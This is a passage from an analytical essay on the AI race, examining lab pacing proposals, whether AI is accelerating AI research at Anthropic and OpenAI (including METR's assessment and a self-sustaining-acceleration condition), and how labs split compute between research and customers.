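Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, considers the proposals a step in the right direction but expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

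Even Amodei's more modest target has this problem. He says that coordinated pacing could give labs the time they need without sacrificing the American lead, but an extra year or two is longer than the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks claimed in June. To keep the lead, either China would have to slow down too, or export controls would have to delay it by about as much as American labs delay themselves. The plan may therefore depend most on its third step, which Amodei makes conditional on what is possible with authoritarian governments.

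### Asking for a slower race while running in it

In the two-lab game, a lab that can't trust its rival should race for now and support any rule that would make both labs stop. These positions are consistent. A factory owner can favour a pollution law and keep polluting until it passes, because cleaning up alone would raise the factory's costs and barely improve the air.

A lab with no interest in safety might say the same things. If the leader has a 60% chance of staying ahead in an open race and an 80% chance under a limit that slows every lab equally, it should support the limit even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. Public support for pacing therefore gives outsiders little evidence of a lab's motives. Accepting a limit that sets the leader back more than its rivals would be stronger evidence, and so would slowing down alone. Anthropic has done a little to slow down alone, with the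 short waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run.

Racing in the meantime also creates a problem that the factory owner doesn't face. If Anthropic's models help to build better models, each month at full speed uses up some of the time that a later agreement is meant to save. The longer an agreement takes, the less Anthropic's support for one excuses its speed.

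Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if others verifiably did so, but it didn't say how much its rivals would have to slow or what proof it would accept. A lab that wanted to keep racing could always say the proof was insufficient. If Anthropic set a threshold in advance, outsiders could see whether it kept its word, and OpenAI and Google would have something definite to match.

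## How strongly better AI speeds up AI research

The pressure to race and the value of slowing down both depend on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Naam thinks this effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR thinks progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a lab can progress twice as fast with AI and still slow down once it stops adding people and chips.

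### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress accelerates by itself when, with staff and chips held constant, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the pace of new improvements by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues break that effect into parts that a lab could try to measure.

Part of the effect is direct. Past gains have used up the easy ideas, so a 1% rise in efficiency by itself increases the pace by only *a*%, where *a* is normally below 1. The rest comes through better models. The same 1% rise makes models *m*% more capable. Each 1% of extra capability adds *ε*% to the lab's research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute. Each 1% of extra effort then increases the pace by *b*%. Growth accelerates if

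*a* + *b* × *ε* × *m* > 1

Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

*b*/(1 − *a*) × *ε* × *m* > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call *b*/(1 − *a*) the return to research. It is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The whole left side works like the *k* of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. A 1% gain in efficiency increases research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by a further *k*%.

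Nobody can observe *a* or *b* directly, but researchers can still estimate the return to research from a long period of steady progress. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the growth in research effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. Labs' staff and their chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

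In an earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated what would happen once AI did all the research. They concluded that efficiency gains could outpace diminishing returns, so progress could accelerate even without more chips. The historical record shows no such acceleration during the period when people did the research. The question for today's labs is how much each better model speeds up research while people still do part of it.

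### The numbers

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Epoch therefore estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The index has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

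Across many models, each doubling of training compute has gone with about 4.5 more points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same, since either one doubles the effective amount of training. In their units, which treat the index as the logarithm of capability, *m* is then about 6.5. With a return to research of 1, the condition becomes

1 × *ε* × 6.5 > 1

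so *ε* must exceed about 0.15. In other words, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The real figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a *k* of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

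Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, and people's work is only part of research effort. If it counts for half, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point. On the other hand, these figures are averages over 16 points, and the latest point may be worth much more than the first, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

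The result also depends heavily on the return to research. Published estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency vary widely, and each implies a different threshold. The table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
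| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The lowest estimate covers only the first stage of training, at frontier scale, while the highest is meant to cover every stage. If the highest is right, the 9% that falls short in the main calculation would be enough. The error could also be in the other direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency isn't keeping up, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and judging by the table, it can't rule out either answer.

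### How much a better model adds

*ε* has the least evidence of the three numbers in the condition. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic is indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into each hour without it. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

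Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the real gain. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, and an agent can easily write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100.

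Tests of the models themselves give mixed results. In figures from Anthropic and OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues collected, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Such results are hard to turn into a value for *ε*, because benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up when a lab trains a real model. If a lab's agents can speed up a program but can't reliably work out why a training run failed, the lab still has to wait for people to do that.

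Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating *ε* from a lab's spending. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that one extra index point is worth about 15–30% more copies of the old model. If a lab divides its money sensibly, *ε* equals that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running agents. Even at 30%, *ε* would exceed the 0.15 threshold only if agents took more than half of research spending. At 15%, a lab would have to spend its whole research budget on agents just to reach it.

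No lab publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues think agents probably still cost labs much less than staff and experiments do. If so, this method gives an *ε* well below the threshold. However, the method relies on old data about the trade-off and assumes labs already know what their agents are worth. A lab that has been too slow to adopt agents would spend too little on them, so the calculation would understate *ε*.

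### Whether researchers can replace chips

A lab that runs more agents gets more research labour but no more chips for experiments. If extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, *ε* can stay high as the lab adds agents. If it can't, *ε* falls towards zero as the agents wait for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer which is true from how labs have spent their money.

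Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how much a lab changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. If a lab raises its compute per researcher by more than 1% when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it raises it by less than 1%, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits research however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose. In that case human researchers could have caused one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

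Their data consisted of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simpler of their two analyses gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. This implies that if researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

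The other analysis counted experiments instead of raw compute. Because larger models need larger trials, Whitfill and Wu divided each lab's research compute by the compute it used for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

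The two results conflict because calculations became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but frontier models grew so fast that experiments at their scale became more expensive. Labs bought far more calculations as the price fell, as they would if compute were replacing researchers. They also spent a growing share of their money on experiments despite the rising price, which is consistent with researchers being of little use without experiments.

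Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that each lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, which is a serious problem for an analysis of how that number responds to prices. The simpler analysis has better data but ignores the growth in the size of experiments. Adding training compute to it made a huge difference, when it should have made none if the model were right.

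The speedup from better AI depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a trial a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand trials with the compute for one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu treat the ratio of frontier run size to trial size as fixed. AI that chose or interpreted small trials better than people do would raise this ratio, which would partly make up for a shortage of chips. Their data can't show whether this is happening, because it ends in 2024 and their analysis assumes that AI did none of the research up to then.

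### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another way to judge the feedback is to check whether models have started improving faster at a lab that uses AI heavily. METR had unusual access to do this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for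 such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding newer unreleased models raised it.

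Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a correction, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, found that the scores also fit a single large jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a jump from moving to a larger model might not happen again.

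METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Given the 1.9-fold figure, this means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It is less sure about the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when other causes probably mattered more.

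Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Readers therefore have to trust the 80% figure, which matters more than any other for judging self-improvement, without being able to check it.

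That trust has some basis, because METR's conclusions didn't always match those Anthropic published. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

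### Twice as fast at what?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or an expert can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so a lab could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with models that improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and optimisation but slowly at running a company or planning a war.

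Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only some parts of the training process. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can at most halve. Other improvements have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already gets half of the chip's theoretical performance, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress meets the condition for a while and then falls back below it.

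Narrow progress could still spread, since a system built only to lower training costs might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. For the race, though, the distinction between narrow and general progress weakens the link between a lab's research speed and what it can do with the resulting model. A doubled pace of progress on an index of benchmarks is good evidence about narrow capability, but much weaker evidence that a lab is approaching the kind of power Aschenbrenner expects the winner to have.

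### From a doubled pace to a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasons that people are only one input to progress, so AI must have sped up their work by much more than a factor of two.

Capability comes from training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress depends entirely on improving algorithms faster. They would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives a wider range of two to three times as fast.

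Improving algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the multiple is about ten today, while Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since large teams work less efficiently.

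Cotra finds that if better AI keeps speeding up AI progress, and the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

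Cunningham and colleagues' condition can be used to check the extrapolation. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores are now rising by about 29 points a year. Even if AI gave no help at the start of that year, so that the whole tenfold gain in labour came within it, labour grew by about 8% per point. If labour is half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, research effort grew by about 4% per point. That gives a *k* of about 0.26 with a return to research of 1, and about 0.54 with the highest return in the table. This calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's version of the index is worth the same as a point on Epoch's. With either return, Cotra's tenfold figure implies a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself.

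Cotra could answer that an average over the past year is a poor guide to the next, because each new model may add more than the last. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well. Recent forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The extrapolation therefore deserves some weight as a warning, but it is a weak forecast because it assumes from one observed doubling, with a wide margin of error, that more will follow at shrinking intervals.

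### Faster without being self-sustaining

If a lab's staff and chips keep growing at their previous rate, a loop with a *k* of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. For example, if threefold annual growth in research effort would triple efficiency each year without the loop, efficiency would eventually rise ninefold each year with it. But if the lab then stopped hiring and buying chips, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

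A doubled pace is therefore roughly what a loop of this strength would produce, but it doesn't prove that *k* is 0.5. A loop with *k* above 1 would also pass through a doubling as it sped up, and a single jump to a larger kind of model would look much the same for a few months. These three possibilities lead to very different futures, and one year of scores isn't enough to distinguish them. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 is harder to reconcile with METR's result. At 0.2 the pace rises by only a quarter, which fits only if the acceleration is near the bottom of its range or AI caused much less of it than METR estimates.

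Money can also keep progress accelerating when the research loop alone would not. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include these financial loops. The loops work more slowly than the research loop because data centres take time to build, but they are clearly already operating at the level of a single fast-growing company. A lab that lost its investors would also lose this source of acceleration.

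Estimates of *k* also depend on how much of past progress came from algorithms. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as whatever progress training compute doesn't explain, and outsiders know little about the compute behind models released since 2024. If a model took a third of the compute that researchers assumed, its algorithms were three times as efficient as they thought. If such errors grew over time, efficiency would be growing faster than in published estimates, the return to research would be higher, and the threshold would be closer to the 7% at the bottom of the table. Errors in the other direction would raise the threshold. If algorithms supplied 80% of earlier progress, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total, and Cotra's estimate of the initial gain in labour would fall to about fivefold. AI would then be helping researchers less than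 Cotra thinks, but the same amount of help would produce more progress.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic gains have so far been larger at large scales, so better algorithms may need larger training runs before they improve results. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would then run out of ways to use its new ideas, even if it kept having them.

At Anthropic, the lab with the best evidence, *k* is probably below 1 and well above its level two years ago. The evidence that *k* is below 1 is weaker than the evidence that it is rising, because the first conclusion depends on a return to research near 1, and the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress implies a return of about 2.1.

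### What data would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish three kinds of figures: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments, agents and data, and how many of their technical advances came from AI. The first two would be enough to determine the return to research. The threshold ranges from 7% to 18% across published estimates of that return. Figures for training compute since 2024 would help most in measuring efficiency growth, because outsiders have had to guess them.

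The direct way to measure *ε* is a randomised trial inside a lab. Managers would give some teams the newest model and others an older one, with equal staff and experimental compute, and compare their progress after a few months. Adjacent models may be too similar for a trial to tell apart. But with models six index points apart, the threshold is a 2.5-fold difference in research output if the return to research is 1, and about 1.6-fold if it is 2.1, and a trial could detect either difference. At Anthropic's current rate, a model falls six points behind in about eleven weeks.

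Such a trial would slow research during a race, because half of the teams would have to work with an inferior tool. It would also need a better measure of research output than lines of code or experiments run. One option is to record how much each team reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, then repeat the test at a larger scale to see whether the reductions held.

Labs could test whether researchers can replace chips by varying the labour and compute that teams receive. They could use agents as the extra labour, which would cost less than hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. If the managers said that doubling either one alone would achieve little, that would suggest a shortage of chips would soon limit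 the loop. Survey answers can be unreliable, but these managers divide real budgets between researchers and compute every week.

If METR repeated its analysis each year, the results would show whether the pace levels off at about double or keeps rising. METR would also need to publish how fast Anthropic's staff and chips had grown, because a second doubling would mean something different if chips had quadrupled than if they had stayed level. Anthropic objects that releasing evidence could let rivals copy its methods. But a single percentage for each index point would reveal very little, and evaluators already working inside the labs could calculate it.

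## How labs divide their compute between research and customers

If labs are racing to improve AI with AI, the race should be visible in how they use their chips. A racing lab would move compute from customers to research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, and would give more of its research compute to agents. Judging by the few public figures, labs are, if anything, moving compute from research to customers. But OpenAI, at least, has begun to give more of its research compute to agents, and that shift is happening fast.

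### OpenAI's chips in 2024

The best baseline comes from Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), which draws on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. In them, OpenAI put that year's compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research. It had spread the cost of the research compute over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI adds the two together, for a total of $5 billion.

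That makes OpenAI's research share about 74%. The guess about accounting hardly matters, since one year would give 69% and three years 77%. The bigger problem is that the $1.8 billion presumably leaves out Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products, on its own chips. If Microsoft spent as much on serving users as OpenAI did, which is probably an overestimate, research took only 58% of the compute behind OpenAI's models.

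Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 would cost about $350 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of operations and converted that into dollars. The estimates for all the models came to about $500 million, a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. The remaining 90% went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, so experiments made up a smaller share than the title might suggest.

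Other AI companies divide their spending similarly to OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026) made the same calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from one video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

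These are shares of spending, and shares of the calculations performed would look different. Denain and Wu point out that chips do less useful work during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs, than during a final training run. Even so, the size of a lab's largest training run, which outsiders often use to judge its effort, is a poor guide to how much compute it uses for research. The figures also mean that a lab could shift a lot of compute towards self-improvement without taking any from its customers, because most of its research compute is outside the final run and managers can reassign it.

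### Customers gained ground in 2025

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with about 53% going to research, consistent with the roughly even split reported for that year.

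Epoch AI used figures reported by The Information, which put Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion in 2025. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in total, the research share was about 60%.

| | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2024** | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | about $9 billion | about $8 billion | about 53% |
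| **Anthropic, 2025** | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 60% |

On these numbers, OpenAI's research share fell by about 20 percentage points in a year, because its research spending grew by 80% while its spending on customers more than quadrupled. The fall might be only five points if the 2025 total includes Microsoft's chips and the 2024 total doesn't, and the 2025 inputs are rounded projections that could easily be wrong by more than that. Still, a large rise would require many errors in the same direction.

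In the AI 2027 compute forecast, Dean expected the customers' share to fall instead. The 2025 figures don't yet refute this, because he expected most of the drop in 2027. But customers drew a larger share of compute in the first year than he forecast.

Research compute can also grow quickly while its share of the total falls. With $50 billion to spend in 2026, OpenAI could cut its research share to a third and still have nearly twice as much research compute as in 2025. Its research compute would shrink only if the share fell below 18%. A rival worried about how quickly OpenAI can improve its models should therefore watch the amount of research compute, though the share is better evidence of whether OpenAI is giving up sales to go faster.

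### A hundredfold rise within research

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, reports that coding agents' share of the company's research compute rose a hundredfold over the previous six months. The figure covers agents working for OpenAI's own staff.

A share can't exceed 100%, so the agents' share must have started at 1% or less. A hundredfold increase would have brought it to 10% if it started at 0.1%, but only to 1% if it started at 0.01%. OpenAI published neither the starting share nor the final one. The difference matters because agents that use a tenth of research compute are already competing with experiments for chips, while agents that use a hundredth are not.

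Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work, each token would have needed at least 4.5 times as much compute, unless total research compute had shrunk. A move to larger models could explain some of that increase. The token figure may also include teams outside research, such as sales and finance, whose use of agents grew more slowly. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, but it warns that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

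A rise in coding agents' share of research compute doesn't show whether research is gaining chips at the expense of customers. Suppose a lab cuts research from 50% to 40% of its compute and gives the difference to customers, while coding agents go from 0.1% to 10% of research compute. Agents now use 4% of the lab's total compute, up from 0.05%. The lab can truthfully announce a hundredfold rise in the agents' share of research compute, even though customers' share of the total has grown by ten percentage points.

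### What a researcher uses in a day

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten was using more than $7,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents were working 3.1 days for every day that a person worked, whereas before June they had done less work than people. In a November follow-up, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). These figures roughly fit the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

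At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI in 250 working days. But that is at the API prices outside developers pay, which include a mark-up over OpenAI's own costs. In 2024, OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and spent $1.8 billion running models for users. If that ratio still holds, $2,400 of use costs OpenAI about $1,200 in compute.

Prices can also exaggerate growth. Most of the rise before September came in a few weeks from late July, when the median rose from about $160 a day to about $600. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, guesses that this was when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's tokens have a higher price than those of earlier models, researchers' spending would have jumped even if they had used no more tokens.

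For a rough estimate of the agents' share of OpenAI's compute, suppose 2,000 researchers (an invented number) use an average of $7,000 each a day, since heavy users pull the average well above the median. That is $14 million a day at API prices, or about $7 million at cost. A budget of $50 billion a year is $137 million a day, so the agents would use about 5% of it. If the average were only $2,400, they would use less than 2%. Dean's forecast of 4% for 2026 looks about right.

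Agents probably still use a small share of OpenAI's chips, but if their use keeps doubling every month, a 5% share would become 40% in three months. Before then, either the growth has to slow or OpenAI has to take chips from other uses, the two largest of which are running experiments and serving customers.

### Customers pay for the next chips

A lab that shifts chips from serving customers to research gets more research done now but may get less done later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a financial loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips used to develop still better models. Nobody has a good estimate of the first link, the elasticity of a lab's budget to the capability of its models. But AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown at a similar rate. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster.

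OpenAI tells investors and customers that more capable models make it worthwhile for businesses to take on jobs that used to need too much of a specialist's time. It also says that people find more uses over time, and that users on individual plans send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Serving this use requires chips, however, and a lab can't earn that revenue with chips it has given to its researchers.

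In 2024, OpenAI took in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for users. If cutting that compute reduced revenue at the same ratio, moving $1 billion of it to research would cost roughly $2 billion in sales, enough to rent twice as much compute the following year. The move would pay off only if the research were worth more than those lost sales.

The revenue a lab loses by moving compute from customers to research depends on whose service it cuts. A lab could start with people who use its products for free, and lose little money at first. If it made paying businesses wait, some would move to a rival and might not come back. Research gains the chips immediately, but the lost revenue reduces the lab's compute only when its next contracts come due, perhaps a year or more later. A lab that expects the race to be over by then has little reason to avoid the loss.

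### How investors loosen the loop

Investors can let a lab spend more than its customers pay. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Cunningham and colleagues observe that labs' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, and less on current revenue. A lab could therefore neglect its customers for a while if investors believed the next model would earn the money back. With a convincing story about self-improvement, the lab might even raise more money than it lost in sales.

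By late 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a summary of its stock-market filing by Mowshowitz (2026). In November Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $56–63 billion before fees, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the final offering came to about $81 billion.

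Even these sums fall well short of the up to $567 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on compute, which includes setting up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably counted differently. The $131 billion and the whole share offering together would cover little more than a third of the $567 billion. The rest has to come from customers, or from investors encouraged by Anthropic's business with them.

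That limits how far Anthropic can favour research, whatever its leaders want. They seem to want compute for both research and customers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The totals don't show how Anthropic will divide the chips between the two uses.

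A lab with money can also get chips from outside by outbidding other users, so it needn't take any from its own customers until the supply runs short. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips, and that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But the supply may run short fairly soon. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

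### Signs of rationing

When OpenAI explained how it had made GPT-5.6 cheaper to run, it described a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". Under that constraint, the agents that OpenAI's researchers run use compute that could serve customers. OpenAI could have sold those tokens, so $2,400 a day is closer to the true cost than $1,200. It still lets its researchers use more every month. This is the best public sign that a lab puts research ahead of sales when it has to choose, although the quantities are still small and OpenAI hasn't said that it turned anyone away to make room.

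SpaceX has done the reverse. It built data centres very quickly and then, Epoch AI reports, began renting some of them out, including to Anthropic and Google. A company that thought the race would decide everything would be unlikely to rent chips to the competitors ahead of it. SpaceX may have had more chips than it could use well, or it may have preferred the rental income.

On 7 August 2026, after early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and that it will be put to other uses within research. One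 week at one lab isn't much evidence, but it suggests that chips don't go to customers just because researchers can't use them for their first choice. Anyone designing a limit on a particular model would have to account for chips moving to other research.

### Models that researchers get first

A lab can also favour research by keeping its best model for itself. OpenAI's staff get new models before the public does. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average researcher's daily token use was more than double its peak with the previous model. OpenAI was using Astra internally by 20 July and released it to the public in September.

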